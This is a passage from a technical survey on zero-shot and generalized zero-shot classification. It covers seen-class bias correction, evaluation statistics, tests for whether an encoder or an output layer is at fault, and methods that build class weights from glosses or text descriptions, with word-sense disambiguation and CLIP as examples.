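Subtracting γ changes how the seen classes compare with the unseen ones, but it doesn't change the order of the unseen classes among themselves. To get an unseen-class item right, a classifier must therefore already give the correct class a higher score than every other unseen class. This sets a limit for every value of γ:

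accuracy on unseen classes, choosing among all classes ≤ accuracy on unseen classes, choosing among unseen classes only

The right-hand side is 73.4% for SynC on the animals, so the correction can recover a lot. It is near chance level for an ordinary probe, because nothing in the training data distinguishes one unseen class from another.

The two-dimensional example from earlier shows both situations. Classes A and B have one training example each, and class C has none. After one training step, the input (0.7, 0.7), which belongs to C, scores 0.35 points lower for C than for A or B. At the training examples for A and B, C scores 0.5 points lower than the correct class. Subtracting 0.4 from the scores of A and B therefore makes the probe classify all three inputs correctly. This works by elimination, since C is the only unseen class.

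With a second unseen class, D, the correction would only narrow the answer to C or D, and the choice between them would be random. Similarly, if a word has three unseen senses, a corrected probe would get at most about a third of the items with those senses right, and the correction would lower its accuracy on seen senses.

The harmonic mean can rise well above zero through guessing alone. Suppose a correction makes a probe assign half of all items at random to one of three unseen senses. Its accuracy on seen senses might fall from 72% to 36%, while its accuracy on unseen ones would rise from 0% to about 17%, and the harmonic mean would be 23%. To rule this out, one should also report accuracy on unseen-class items when the probe can choose only among unseen classes, next to the accuracy of random guessing.

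Results can be much better if the weights for the missing classes contain information from earlier training. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with networks trained to classify 1,000 kinds of objects in photographs. They fine-tuned these networks on sketches, paintings and cartoons of half the classes in each test collection, then tested them on all the classes. The table shows average accuracy over two collections and the harmonic mean of these averages. The last row is a best case, because it uses the test data to choose γ.

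| | Classes in fine-tuning | Classes left out | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.6% |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| With γ from the average score gap in the training data | 80.3% | 30.5% | 44.2% |
| With γ from classes held out of the training data | 60.1% | 54.0% | 56.9% |
| With the best γ for the test data | 73.6% | 47.6% | 57.8% |

After the correction, the network recognised the left-out classes better than before fine-tuning, even though it had seen no sketches or paintings of them. Mai and colleagues found that fine-tuning had moved the weight vectors of these classes in nearly the same direction, as we would expect for classes that get only pushes. This shared movement lowers the classes' scores but largely preserves the differences between their vectors, which contain what the network learned about the classes in pretraining.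 In an ordinary probe, the differences between unseen classes come only from the random starting weights, so they contain nothing useful.

Mai and colleagues also kept the encoder frozen and trained only the linear layer, starting from its pretrained weights. The area under the seen–unseen curve rose from 0.083 to 0.218. Guessing can't explain this result, because each test had at least 100 left-out classes. A model that guessed among them would be right at most 1% of the time, and its area could not exceed about 0.01. A linear layer on a frozen encoder can therefore keep useful scores for classes without new examples if its starting weights were already informative. The network was pretrained on labelled photographs of these classes, so they are not strictly unseen. Mai and colleagues caution that a correction alone would probably not be enough if training had destroyed the relations between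 the classes.

Even after correction, results depend heavily on how informative the scores are. Chao and colleagues tested SynC on 2,000 ImageNet classes, half of them unseen, and used the correction throughout. When they described each class by a word vector of its name, the area was 0.04. Replacing the word vectors with averages of image vectors from each class raised the area to 0.08 with one image per class, 0.20 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. An ordinary classifier with labelled examples of all 2,000 classes reached 0.35.

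### Recent work on seen-class bias

The 2016 correction is still in use. *Hyperbolic Multimodal Generative Representation Learning for Generalized Zero-Shot Multimodal Information Extraction* (2026), for example, applies it to a system that extracts information from text combined with images. The correction also works well with newer image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports results for PSVMA, a 2023 method, on a newer collection of pictures of the same 50 animals. PSVMA was right 77.6% of the time when it chose among only the ten unseen animals. When it chose among all 50 with corrected scores, its accuracy was still 69.9% on unseen animals and 84.4% on seen ones, for a harmonic mean of 76.5%.

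The same experiments show why reporting results for only one γ is risky. Peng and colleagues made tiny changes to the pictures, designed to cause mistakes. Under stronger versions of this attack, PSVMA's harmonic mean on the animals fell to zero with the original γ but was between 33% and 39% with a new one. Much of the apparent collapse was a shift in the balance between seen and unseen classes, which the full curve would have shown.

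A value of γ that works on one dataset may also fail on another. Thong and Snoek argue that seen-class bias is stronger when the descriptions of seen and unseen classes resemble each other. The average similarity was about 1.6 times as high for a flower dataset as for a scene dataset. This measures how easy the classes are to confuse, not the bias itself.

Adding new classes to a trained classifier introduces another source of bias. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) computes weight vectors for the new classes from text descriptions. These vectors differ in scale from the trained ones, so comparing all the scores directly favours the seen classes. *CAST* instead applies softmax separately to the seen and new classes, then chooses the group whose top class has the higher probability. But the result then depends on the size of each group. If all scores within each group were equal,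 the top probability would be 10% in a group of ten classes and 2.5% in a group of forty.

Chew and colleagues' best handwriting recognition system first decides whether a word is new. It raised accuracy on unseen words from 77% to 93.1% and lowered accuracy on seen words from 93% to 90.3%, so the harmonic mean rose from 84% to 91.7%. Part of the gain on unseen words probably comes from searching a much shorter list.

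All of these corrections adjust the balance between seen and unseen classes. Improving accuracy on one group without reducing it on the other usually takes better scores. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for CLIP. It trains one prompt for the seen classes and another for general use, then merges their text vectors. This raised the average harmonic mean over 11 datasets, and the resulting curve went beyond the point a single prompt could reach.

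### How much could be chance

Even a well-chosen measure is uncertain if the test has few items. The next table applies the earlier formulas to the *FEWS* results for three numbers of unseen-class items: 5,000, as in the zero-shot test split; 150, as in the comparison with human annotators; and 50, as in the development set of the WSD Evaluation Framework. The last two columns assume that the probe got every unseen-class item wrong, and the harmonic mean also assumes that the probe's accuracy on seen classes is exactly 72.14%.

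| Unseen-class items | Margin of error on the bi-encoder's 66.5% | Highest plausible accuracy of the probe | Highest plausible harmonic mean of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±1.3 points | 0.06% | 0.1% |
| 150 | ±7.6 points | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 50 | ±13.1 points | 5.8% | 10.8% |

The probe got none of the 5,000 items right, so its true harmonic mean is very unlikely to be above 0.1%. If it had got none right on a test of only 50 items, the true value could still be almost 11%.

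The best way to compare two systems on the same items is to count only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the systems were equally good, each would be right on about half of these, and the difference between their counts would usually be less than 1.96 times the square root of the number of such items. For example, if one system alone is right on 10 items in a test of 50 and the other alone is right on 5, the difference of 5 is well below the threshold of 7.6 and could easily be due to chance. In a test of 150 items with the same proportions, the counts would be 30 and 15. The difference of 15 would exceed the threshold of 13.1, although the gap in accuracy is ten points in both tests.

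These margins cover only the variation that comes from the choice of test items. Results also vary between training runs and with the choice of unseen classes, and a larger test set doesn't reduce either kind of variation. Thong and Snoek therefore report averages over three runs, and Chao and colleagues average their bird results over four ways of dividing the species into seen and unseen.

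## How to tell whether the encoder or the output layer is at fault

When a probe gets every unseen-class item wrong, the cause may be that the encoder's vectors don't separate those classes from the others, or that the vectors separate them well but the output layer has no usable weights for those classes. The score is zero in both cases, so finding the cause takes further tests. The table lists three in the order one would run them. Each uses held-out classes, which have labelled examples, none of which the probe trained on.

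| Test | If accuracy on held-out classes is good | If it is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the encoder frozen and give held-out classes centroids | The vectors separate the classes, so the output layer is at fault | The encoder, the choice of layer, the labels or a shortage of examples could be at fault |
| Train the encoder too, but keep one weight vector per class | Unexpected, so check for leaked examples | Expected whether or not the encoder is good |
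| Keep the encoder frozen and make class weights from descriptions | The vectors separate the classes, and the descriptions identify them | Train a probe on examples of these classes. If it does well, the descriptions are at fault, and otherwise probably the encoder |

### Centroids for held-out classes

In the nearest-centroid classifier described earlier, examples of one class don't affect the centroid of another, so there are no pushes. Labels don't affect a frozen encoder either, so its vectors for a class are the same whether or not the probe had examples of that class. The test takes four steps:

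1. Choose some classes with several labelled examples and remove all of these examples from the probe's training data.
2. Train the probe and test it on some of the removed examples.
3. Use the other removed examples to compute centroids for the held-out classes. Compute centroids for the seen classes from the same number of examples each.
4. Test the nearest-centroid classifier on the same items as the probe, with the same candidate sets.

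If the probe gets almost nothing right and the centroids get most items right, the encoder is not the problem.

The number of examples per centroid matters because averaging cancels out details peculiar to a single sentence. Suppose half of each vector's squared length comes from its class and half from unrelated details of the sentence. The cosine similarity between a new input and its class's centroid will then be about 0.50 if the centroid comes from one example, but 0.67 if it comes from ten. Seen classes with many examples would therefore have an unfair advantage.

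The zero-shot senses in *FEWS* are unsuitable for this test because they have only one example each. The few-shot split would work better, since one could withhold its senses' training examples from the probe and use them to compute centroids instead.

Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) ran an early centroid experiment with BERT in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. They computed a centroid for every sense in SemCor and tested on the WSD Evaluation Framework, using the most common sense for words missing from SemCor. The F1 score was 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense and 70.1 for the same method with the older encoder ELMo. It also beat the best earlier published result they compared with. The probe that Blevins and Zettlemoyer later trained on BERT scored only 2.6 points higher, so simple averages recover most of what a trained probe gets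 from the vectors.

The most thorough centroid test here is in *How Much Do Encoder Models Know About Word Senses?* (Teglia, Tedeschi and Navigli, 2025). The paper uses two collections of labelled sentences, SemCor and one from the Oxford Dictionary of English, and leaves out words with only one sense and senses with fewer than five examples. It builds centroids from 80% of the remaining examples and tests them on the other 20%, repeating this for each of the 12 layers of several encoders. The table shows F1 scores for four of the encoders, with the best layer in brackets.

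| Encoder | SemCor, best layer | SemCor, last layer | Oxford, best layer | Oxford, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.2 (10) | 67.9 | 88.7 (11) | 88.6 |
| RoBERTa | 69.7 (10) | 65.6 | 87.7 (11) | 86.5 |
| ELECTRA | 70.2 (9) | 67.0 | 86.6 (5) | 82.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 71.1 (7 and 8) | 55.2 | 90.5 (7) | 75.9 |

The words averaged just under three senses each, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. All four encoders therefore separate many senses without training on sense labels. A few examples are enough, since DeBERTa-v3 still reached 70.9 on SemCor and 88.1 on the Oxford sentences with exactly five per sense.

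### Rare senses

Teglia and colleagues removed the rarest senses, which are the most likely to be unseen in practice. If encoders represent rare senses less well, a good average score might not show it.

Gessler and Schneider found such a weakness. They took a word in a sentence, ranked other sentences containing the same word by the similarity of the word's vectors, and checked how many of the top 50 used it in the same sense. For words with fewer than 500 occurrences in OntoNotes, BERT scored 41.6 on rare senses and 81.9 on common ones. The real difference is smaller, because a random ranking would score 11.6 on rare senses and 62.4 on common ones, and even a perfect ranking could reach only 82.0 and 93.9. The next table therefore shows how much of the gap between the random score and the perfect one each encoder closed.

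| Encoder | Rare senses | Common senses |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43% | 62% |
| RoBERTa | 30% | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 10% | 23% |

BERT's vectors contain less usable information about rare senses, but still a substantial amount. With GPT-2's last layer, poor accuracy on rare senses could well be the encoder's fault. Differences between encoders are also hard to predict from other tests. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT and does better on a standard set of language tasks, but it did worse here.

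### Which layer to use

People often take the vectors from an encoder's last layer, as Blevins and colleagues did for the *FEWS* probe. In the centroid tests, BERT's last layer scored only 1.3 points below its best layer on SemCor and 0.1 points below on the Oxford sentences, so a different layer would not have made the probe succeed. DeBERTa-v3's last layer scored about 15 points below layers 7 and 8, so using it could make a good encoder look poor.

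Teglia and colleagues also measured how similar DeBERTa-v3's vectors for a word are in different SemCor sentences. In layer 7, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 for sentences with the same sense and 0.48 for sentences with different senses. In the last layer, the averages were 0.82 and 0.79, a small difference for a centroid classifier to use in separating the senses. The last layer may still contain the information, though. Such high similarities suggest that all the vectors share a large component, and subtracting the mean or training a linear probe might reveal differences that are hard to see in cosine similarity.

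The best depth varies between models. BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to predict hidden words, did best near the end. ELECTRA and DeBERTa-v3, which were trained to detect words that another model had replaced, did best in or just after the middle. But the middle is not always a safe choice. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on each layer of Gemma-12B, using SemCor's 1,000 most frequent senses. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths and then partly recovered, but the later layers did not overtake the early ones.

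*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) combines layers instead, summing the last four before computing centroids for two kinds of meaning that "may" and "must" can have. For DeBERTa-v3, this would mix the weak last layer with three better ones.

The safest approach is to test every layer on a development set that includes held-out classes. This takes little compute with a frozen encoder, because a single run over the data produces the vectors of all layers. If a middle layer performs best, one can also drop the layers above it. Teglia and colleagues fine-tuned the first seven layers of DeBERTa-v3 to match sentences with glosses and got an F1 score of 79.5, the same as with all twelve layers. Training took 22 hours instead of 38.

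### When the centroids do badly

Poor centroid accuracy is harder to interpret than good accuracy, because the centroids may have been computed from too few examples. Plotting accuracy against the number of examples per centroid is a way to check this. Heyden and colleagues did this for the ten unseen classes in a collection of animal pictures. Accuracy rose steeply up to about five pictures per class and then levelled off. If a curve levels off at a low value, more examples won't help, and the vectors or the labels are the more likely problem.

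The similarity measure may also be at fault, since the rogue dimensions described earlier can dominate cosine similarity. A linear probe can learn to ignore these dimensions, so it is worth training one on examples of the held-out classes before concluding that the encoder is at fault. Coenen and colleagues similarly trained a linear transformation to bring uses of the same word sense closer together. It raised the F1 score for BERT's last layer only from 71.1 to 71.5, but it helped more in earlier layers, where plain centroids had missed some of the information.

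The sense inventory may also draw finer distinctions than people can apply reliably. DeBERTa-v3's best score was almost 20 points lower on SemCor than on the Oxford sentences, although words had about as many senses in both. Teglia and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the example sentences, which are much more alike across a word's senses in SemCor.

Repeating the test with similar senses merged can show how much fine distinctions matter. Philippov and colleagues rescored the 2020 bi-encoder after combining WordNet senses that readers don't reliably tell apart. Its accuracy rose from 79.7% to 91.0%, so more than half of its original errors were confusions between merged senses. Merging makes the task easier for any system, and the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent sense also rose, from 61.6% to 76.6%. But an encoder that does well on merged senses and badly on the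 original ones still separates the main meanings.

### Training the encoder with the same output layer

Training the encoder should help if the frozen vectors are the whole problem, but it didn't help Blevins and Zettlemoyer's word-sense classifier. Larger encoders made little difference either. On the development set, the frozen probe scored 68.6 with BERT-base, 67.5 with BERT-large, 68.1 with RoBERTa-base and 69.5 with RoBERTa-large. With only 455 test words, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

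Fine-tuning still provides no example that connects an unseen class to its inputs, and it can even add a second push. When the encoder is trainable, gradient descent also changes its weights, in a way that tends to move the input vector h as follows:

h ← h + η × [(y_1 − p_1) w_1 + (y_2 − p_2) w_2 + … + (y_K − p_K) w_K]

An unseen class u is never the correct class during training, so its contribution to the change is always −η p_u w_u. Training therefore pushes the encoder's output vectors away from the weight vectors of unseen classes, while those weight vectors also move away from the inputs.

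Accuracy on seen classes is more informative about the encoder than failure on unseen classes after fine-tuning, which is not evidence against it. Radford and colleagues preferred to evaluate image encoders with linear classifiers because fine-tuning can make up for weak pretrained vectors and so hide the weakness. If fine-tuning greatly improves accuracy on seen classes, that suggests the frozen vectors lacked something useful. No gain is weaker evidence that the vectors were good enough, since fine-tuning can also fail when there are too few examples.

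For image encoders, the advantage of fine-tuning seems to shrink as the encoders improve. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (Bensaid, Ben Ayed et al., 2026) compares a light form of fine-tuning with a probe that uses class names and keeps the encoder frozen, averaging results over 11 datasets with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. With CLIP, fine-tuning was 0.7 to 2.0 points more accurate. With PE-Core-L, a larger and more recent model of the same kind, fine-tuning was 1.2 points more accurate with one image per class, and both methods reached 91.4% with sixteen. Every class had at least one labelled image, so the comparison measures how useful the frozen vectors are but doesn't show how either method would handle unseen classes.

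### Changing only the output layer

The most direct test is to keep the encoder's vectors and replace the probe's weights with weights made from descriptions. Blevins and Zettlemoyer came close to this when they froze parts of their bi-encoder, which computes each sense's weights from its gloss. The table shows F1 scores on the development set.

| System | Encoder for sentences | Source of the sense weights | F1 score |
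|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Frozen | Labelled examples | 68.6 |
| Bi-encoder, sentence encoder frozen | Frozen | Glosses, trained encoder | 70.1 |
| Bi-encoder, gloss encoder frozen | Trained | Glosses, frozen encoder | 68.1 |
| Bi-encoder with one shared encoder | Trained | Glosses, same trained encoder | 74.1 |
| Full bi-encoder | Trained | Glosses, trained encoder | 74.5 |

The first two systems use the same vectors for the words in the test sentences. The one that takes its weights from glosses scored 1.5 points higher than the one that takes them from labelled examples, and it could also choose senses that SemCor doesn't cover. So BERT's frozen vectors work about as well with an output layer that handles unseen senses as with one that doesn't.

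But these are overall scores on the development set, and only 50 of its 375 senses are missing from SemCor. The 1.5-point difference is about seven words, and the published ablations don't include separate scores for unseen senses. Running the version with the frozen sentence encoder on the zero-shot split of *FEWS* would be a much stronger test.

Freezing the gloss encoder lowered the score by 6.4 points, compared with 4.4 for freezing the sentence encoder. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that the gloss encoder needs more adjustment. The 2-point difference amounts to only about nine words, so it may be due to chance, but the conclusion is plausible because nothing in BERT's pretraining makes the vector of a definition resemble the vector of the word it defines. A description-based output layer can therefore also fail because the descriptions' vectors are in the wrong place, even when the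 input vectors are good.

### CLIP's two classifiers

CLIP allows a cleaner comparison because its pretraining already matches images with text. It has one encoder for images and one for text. To classify an image, one puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a cat", encodes the phrases and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models*, write the score of class k, before softmax, as

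v · t_k / τ

where v is the image vector, t_k is the text vector for class k, and τ is a constant that CLIP learned in pretraining. Both vectors have length 1. This is the score in a linear probe without biases, with t_k / τ as the class weight vector. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) likewise treats CLIP's text vectors as the weights of linear probes.

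A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors computes its scores in nearly the same way as classification by class name, but learns its weights from labelled images. If a probe trained on plenty of examples does well and classification by name does badly, the image vectors contain the needed information and the fault is in the weights derived from the names. If both do badly, the image encoder is the more likely cause.

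For this comparison, both classifiers should use the same vectors, but they don't always. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, trains its linear probes on image vectors from before the projection head, the final step that maps images into the space they share with text. A difference between the two scores could then come partly from the projection.

In the original CLIP experiments, Radford and colleagues found that classifiers built from class names were on average as accurate as probes trained on four labelled images per class. On one dataset, a probe needed an estimated 184 images per class to match the class-name classifier, but on a flower dataset and a satellite image dataset, a probe trained on a single image per class was more accurate. Probes trained on all the available examples were 10 to 25 points more accurate than the class-name classifiers on most datasets. Radford and colleagues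 treat these probes' accuracy as a rough upper limit for class-name classifiers, since both are linear classifiers.

The table shows recent figures from Bensaid and colleagues for average accuracy over their 11 datasets, by number of labelled images per class. DINOv3 is an image encoder trained without text, so it has no class-name classifier.

| Classifier | No images | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
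| CLIP, class names | 65.1% | | | |
| CLIP, linear probe | | 45.8% | 68.0% | 78.8% |
| PE-Core-L, class names | 83.8% | | | |
| PE-Core-L, probe that also uses class names | | 87.1% | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| DINOv3, linear probe | | 62.0% | 78.9% | 86.2% |

In this comparison, classifying images with CLIP's class names is still about as accurate as a probe trained on a little under four labelled images per class. With sixteen images per class, the probe is 13.7 points more accurate than the class names, so CLIP's image vectors contain a good deal of information that classifying by name doesn't use. For PE-Core-L, the gap is 7.6 points.

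Bensaid and colleagues also trained on 16 images per class for half the classes in each dataset and used only class names for the other half. As is standard, the classifier chose only among classes in the test image's half. With PE-Core-L's frozen vectors, accuracy was 92.7% on the classes with training images and 88.9% on those without. An ordinary probe trained on the same images would have had no useful weights for the second group, so its failure there would have been entirely the output layer's fault.

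### When the class names are at fault

Sometimes the image vectors are good and the class names are the problem. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds. If both are called "crane", the text encoder can't tell which is meant, as Radford and colleagues point out. The two classes then get identical weights, and no improvement to the image encoder can separate them. Rewording the names is a quick check because it leaves the image vectors unchanged. Better phrasing and averaging over several phrases raised CLIP's accuracy by a mean of almost 5 points across 36 datasets.

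A text encoder can also be a poor match for a good image encoder. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trained CLIP-style models with text encoders of different sizes. Larger text encoders sometimes lowered accuracy with class names, but they didn't lower the average accuracy of linear probes across 31 datasets, so the image vectors had not become worse. Bensaid and colleagues saw a more extreme case with DINOv2, a finished image encoder to which other researchers had added a text component using only 12 million captions. Class names alone were more than 20 points less accurate than a classifier based on labelled images alone.

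The 2026 paper *PrAda* separates the two kinds of error in another way. It examines a system, built on a frozen CLIP encoder, that has to outline each object in a picture and then name it. On 28 datasets, the system often outlined objects accurately but named them wrongly. *PrAda* then replaced the predicted names with the correct ones, so any remaining errors had to come from the outlines.

A low score with class names alone doesn't show whether the encoder or the output layer is at fault. In *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025), CLIP sorted scanned pages by type with an average accuracy of 35.7% over several sets of descriptions. The descriptions may have been ambiguous, or CLIP's image vectors may not distinguish these types of page. A linear probe trained on labelled pages would help distinguish these explanations.

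### When the encoder is at fault

The best evidence that an encoder is at fault comes from replacing it while keeping the output layer and the labelled examples the same. Bensaid and colleagues did nearly this by adding DINOv3's vectors to CLIP's. With 16 images per class and the same class names, average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.2%. CLIP's image vectors therefore lacked useful information that neither training the output layer further nor choosing better class names could have supplied.

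An encoder can also be too weak for seen and unseen classes alike. Heyden and colleagues added weights made from text descriptions to 11 image networks and tested them on the ten unseen animals. Ten of the networks got between 60% and 80% right, depending on the text encoder, but ShuffleNet, a small network, got only between 25% and 54%. On seen animals, ShuffleNet got 43% right, while the others got at least 89%. Since the method worked with the other networks, and ShuffleNet did badly even on classes with plenty of examples, its vectors are the most likely cause of its low scores.

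## How to build class weights from descriptions

An ordinary probe learns each class weight vector from labelled examples of that class. The alternative is to keep the linear score but compute the vector from a description:

w_k = g(description of class k)

score_k = w_k · h

The function g can be a neural network or a single matrix. Developers fit it on the seen classes and then apply it to the descriptions of unseen ones. Accuracy on an unseen class then depends on the quality of its description and on how well g works for descriptions not used to fit it, rather than on arbitrary weights that training has only pushed away from the data.

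### The gloss bi-encoder

For word senses, the description is usually the gloss. In Blevins and Zettlemoyer's bi-encoder, the sentence encoder takes the whole sentence, and its output for the target word is the input vector h. The gloss encoder takes the gloss of each candidate sense, and its output for the marker at the start of the gloss is that sense's weight vector.

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a probe, with a softmax over the word's candidate senses. Each sense's weight vector is an output of the gloss encoder, so gradient descent can change it only by adjusting the encoder's weights, which all glosses share. A training sentence about a factory therefore also changes the vectors of many other glosses, including those of unseen senses. For instance, the encoder can learn that glosses mentioning industry tend to belong with sentences about production.

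Training requires labelled sentences and a gloss for every candidate sense, but no other information about the senses. Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained for 20 passes through SemCor, with each encoder on its own graphics processor. After training, one can run the gloss encoder once over the whole dictionary and store the vectors. These serve as the weights of a linear layer without biases, and adding a sense means encoding one more gloss.

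This system scored 68.9 on senses missing from SemCor, 15 points more than always choosing WordNet's first sense. Blevins and Zettlemoyer also plotted the sentence encoder's vectors for "plant". Frozen BERT already grouped the senses roughly, and training made the groups much tighter. The verb senses were still close together, probably because SemCor has few examples of them.

### Pushes on unseen glosses

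The bi-encoder doesn't remove the pushes entirely. If a word occurs in SemCor, its unseen senses are among the candidates in every training sentence with that word, and they are always wrong. Training therefore tends to move their gloss vectors away from those sentences. Shared weights limit this, since the same encoder must also produce good vectors for glosses that are sometimes correct. But a network as large as BERT can probably memorise some of the glosses that are never correct.

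Results from Blevins and colleagues fit this explanation. They tested three bi-encoders, each trained on different data, on the WSD Evaluation Framework. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Training data | All items | Most frequent senses | Words not in SemCor | Senses not in SemCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCor | 79.0 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 68.9 |
| *FEWS*, then SemCor | 78.8 | 93.7 | 92.2 | 74.8 |
| *FEWS* only | 66.4 | 72.6 | 92.7 | 80.5 |

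The model that never trained on SemCor did best on the senses that SemCor lacks. After further training on SemCor, scores were 5.7 points lower on these senses, but only 0.5 points lower on words that SemCor lacks. Glosses of those words are never wrong candidates during SemCor training, so the training doesn't directly lower their scores. Most of the drop must therefore come from unseen senses of words that occur in SemCor. The model also learns from SemCor which senses are common, and this lowers the relative scores of the missing senses.

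The 80.5 is probably somewhat inflated by the overlap between Wiktionary and WordNet senses mentioned earlier. The *FEWS*-only model also scored 66.4 on all items, barely more than the 65.2 for always choosing the first sense. For ordinary text, training on *FEWS* and then SemCor is the better compromise.

### Vectors from WordNet's relations

WordNet also records how senses are related, for example that an oak is a kind of tree. Blevins and Zettlemoyer compare their bi-encoder with two systems from 2019 that use these relations to give every sense a vector.

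LMMS, by Daniel Loureiro and Alípio Jorge, starts with BERT's vectors for the labelled words in SemCor and averages them into a centroid for each seen sense. It then spreads these vectors through WordNet to the senses without examples. In its simplest form, the rule for an unseen sense u is

w_u = average of the vectors of the senses most closely related to u

If "oak" had no examples but "elm" and "birch" did, "oak" would get the average of their vectors. The system then labels a word with the candidate sense whose vector is most similar to the word's vector. BERT stays frozen, so the method needs only labelled examples of some senses and a network of relations that connects them to the rest.

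With averaging alone, two senses that have the same neighbours get the same vector. This is harmless for "oak" and "ash", because they are never candidates for the same word. But if both senses belong to one word, the system can't choose between them without further information, such as their glosses.

EWISE, by Sawan Kumar and colleagues, combines relations with glosses in three stages:

1. A graph-embedding method gives senses vectors that reflect their relations in WordNet.
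2. A gloss encoder learns to turn each gloss into a vector that agrees with the sense's graph vector.
3. The gloss vectors stay fixed while a separate sentence encoder learns from SemCor to match each word with the right one.

The first two stages need no labelled sentences, so they treat unseen senses the same way as seen ones. Fixing the gloss vectors also prevents training on SemCor from moving them away from the sentence vectors, although the sentence encoder can still learn to produce vectors far from them. The drawback is that the method needs a graph, which a dictionary with definitions but no relations between senses can't supply.

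The next table compares the systems' F1 scores. It includes GlossBERT, another 2019 system, which reads sentences and glosses together.

| System | All items | Less frequent senses | Words not in SemCor | Senses not in SemCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWISE | 71.8 | 31.2 | 91.0 | not given |
| LMMS | 75.4 | not given | not given | not given |
| GlossBERT | 77.0 | not given | not given | not given |
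| Bi-encoder | 79.0 | 52.6 | 91.2 | 68.9 |

EWISE nearly matches the bi-encoder on unseen words but is 21 points behind on less frequent senses. This gap may be due to its sentence encoder, an LSTM (an older type of network) without BERT's pretraining, rather than its design. The comparison includes no scores on unseen senses for EWISE or LMMS, so it can't show which way of using WordNet works better on those senses.

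### Reading the sentence and the gloss together

GlossBERT, by Luyao Huang and colleagues, gives up the class weight vector. It puts the sentence and one gloss into a single copy of BERT, which estimates whether the gloss fits the target word:

score_k = f(sentence, gloss of sense k)

Each labelled sentence provides one "yes" pair, for the correct sense, and one "no" pair for each other candidate. At test time, the model scores the sentence paired with each candidate's gloss and picks the best match. Unseen senses need only a gloss, as with the bi-encoder.

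The advantage of a cross-encoder is that every layer can compare words in the sentence with words in the gloss. A bi-encoder compresses the gloss into one vector without using the sentence, so it may lose a detail that matters for that sentence.

The disadvantage of GlossBERT is that it needs much more computation than a bi-encoder. For a sentence with eight ambiguous words and five candidate senses for each, GlossBERT has to run 40 times, each time on the sentence plus one gloss. A bi-encoder with stored gloss vectors runs once and computes 40 dot products. Longer inputs make the difference larger, because the computation in a network like BERT grows faster than the length of its input.

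GlossBERT was also 2 points less accurate than the bi-encoder, possibly because of its training loss. GlossBERT learns to classify each pair separately, while the bi-encoder's softmax trains it directly to rank the correct gloss above the word's other glosses.

### Adding classes to a trained image classifier

The methods so far train on labelled inputs, but the data used to train an existing classifier may not be available. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (Christensen, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) shows how to add classes to an image classifier without that data. Its method, ICIS, uses the classifier's own weights as training data.

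Every seen class s provides a pair, consisting of a description vector a_s and the trained weight vector w_s. ICIS learns a map from the first to the second:

D(E(a_s)) ≈ w_s

E turns the description into a hidden vector, and D turns the hidden vector into class weights. Each is a single linear layer, and a step between them replaces negative numbers with zero. An unseen class's description goes through the same steps, and the result is added to the classifier as a new row, with no change to the image encoder.

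The map has few pairs to learn from, 150 for a collection of bird species and 40 for a collection of animals. ICIS therefore also trains on three other tasks with the same hidden vectors: reconstructing descriptions from descriptions, reconstructing weights from weights, and predicting descriptions from weights. These tasks discourage the map from discarding information about a class that happens not to matter for the few seen classes.

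Christensen and colleagues described each class with a list of attributes. When the classifier chose only among unseen classes, it got 60.6% right on 50 bird species, 64.6% on 10 kinds of animal and 51.8% on 72 types of scene. Without the additional tasks, it got 52.7%, 50.9% and 48.5%. They had no images for choosing settings such as the size of the hidden vector, so they held out some seen classes and checked how well the map predicted those classes' weights, which requires only a classifier and a list of descriptions.

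### A map with an exact solution

In *CAST*, Heyden and colleagues replace the network with a single matrix P and describe each class by CLIP's text vector for it. They observe that a class's weight vector in a well-trained classifier points in roughly the same direction as the average image vector of that class, and that CLIP's pretraining places text vectors close to the vectors of matching images. If both models organise visual features in similar ways, a linear map may be enough to turn CLIP's text vectors into the classifier's weights.

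To find the map, put the text vectors of the seen classes side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, and their trained weight vectors as the columns of W. *CAST* chooses the P that minimises

‖PZ − W‖² + λ‖P‖²

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term measures how far the computed weights are from the trained ones. The second penalises large entries in P, and the number λ sets its strength. Without this penalty the problem has no unique answer. If CLIP's text vectors have 512 numbers, each row of P has 512 unknowns, but 40 seen animals provide only 40 equations. Statisticians call the version with the penalty ridge regression.

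At the minimum, the derivative with respect to P is zero:

2(PZ − W)Zᵀ + 2λP = 0

Here Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns exchanged. Collecting the terms with P on the left gives

P(ZZᵀ + λI) = WZᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix in brackets always has an inverse when λ is positive, so the solution is

P = WZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The weight vector for an unseen class u with text vector z_u is then P z_u. Computing it requires no images or gradient descent. Heyden and colleagues recommend λ = 1 for text vectors of length 1.

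The solution can also be written in a second way:

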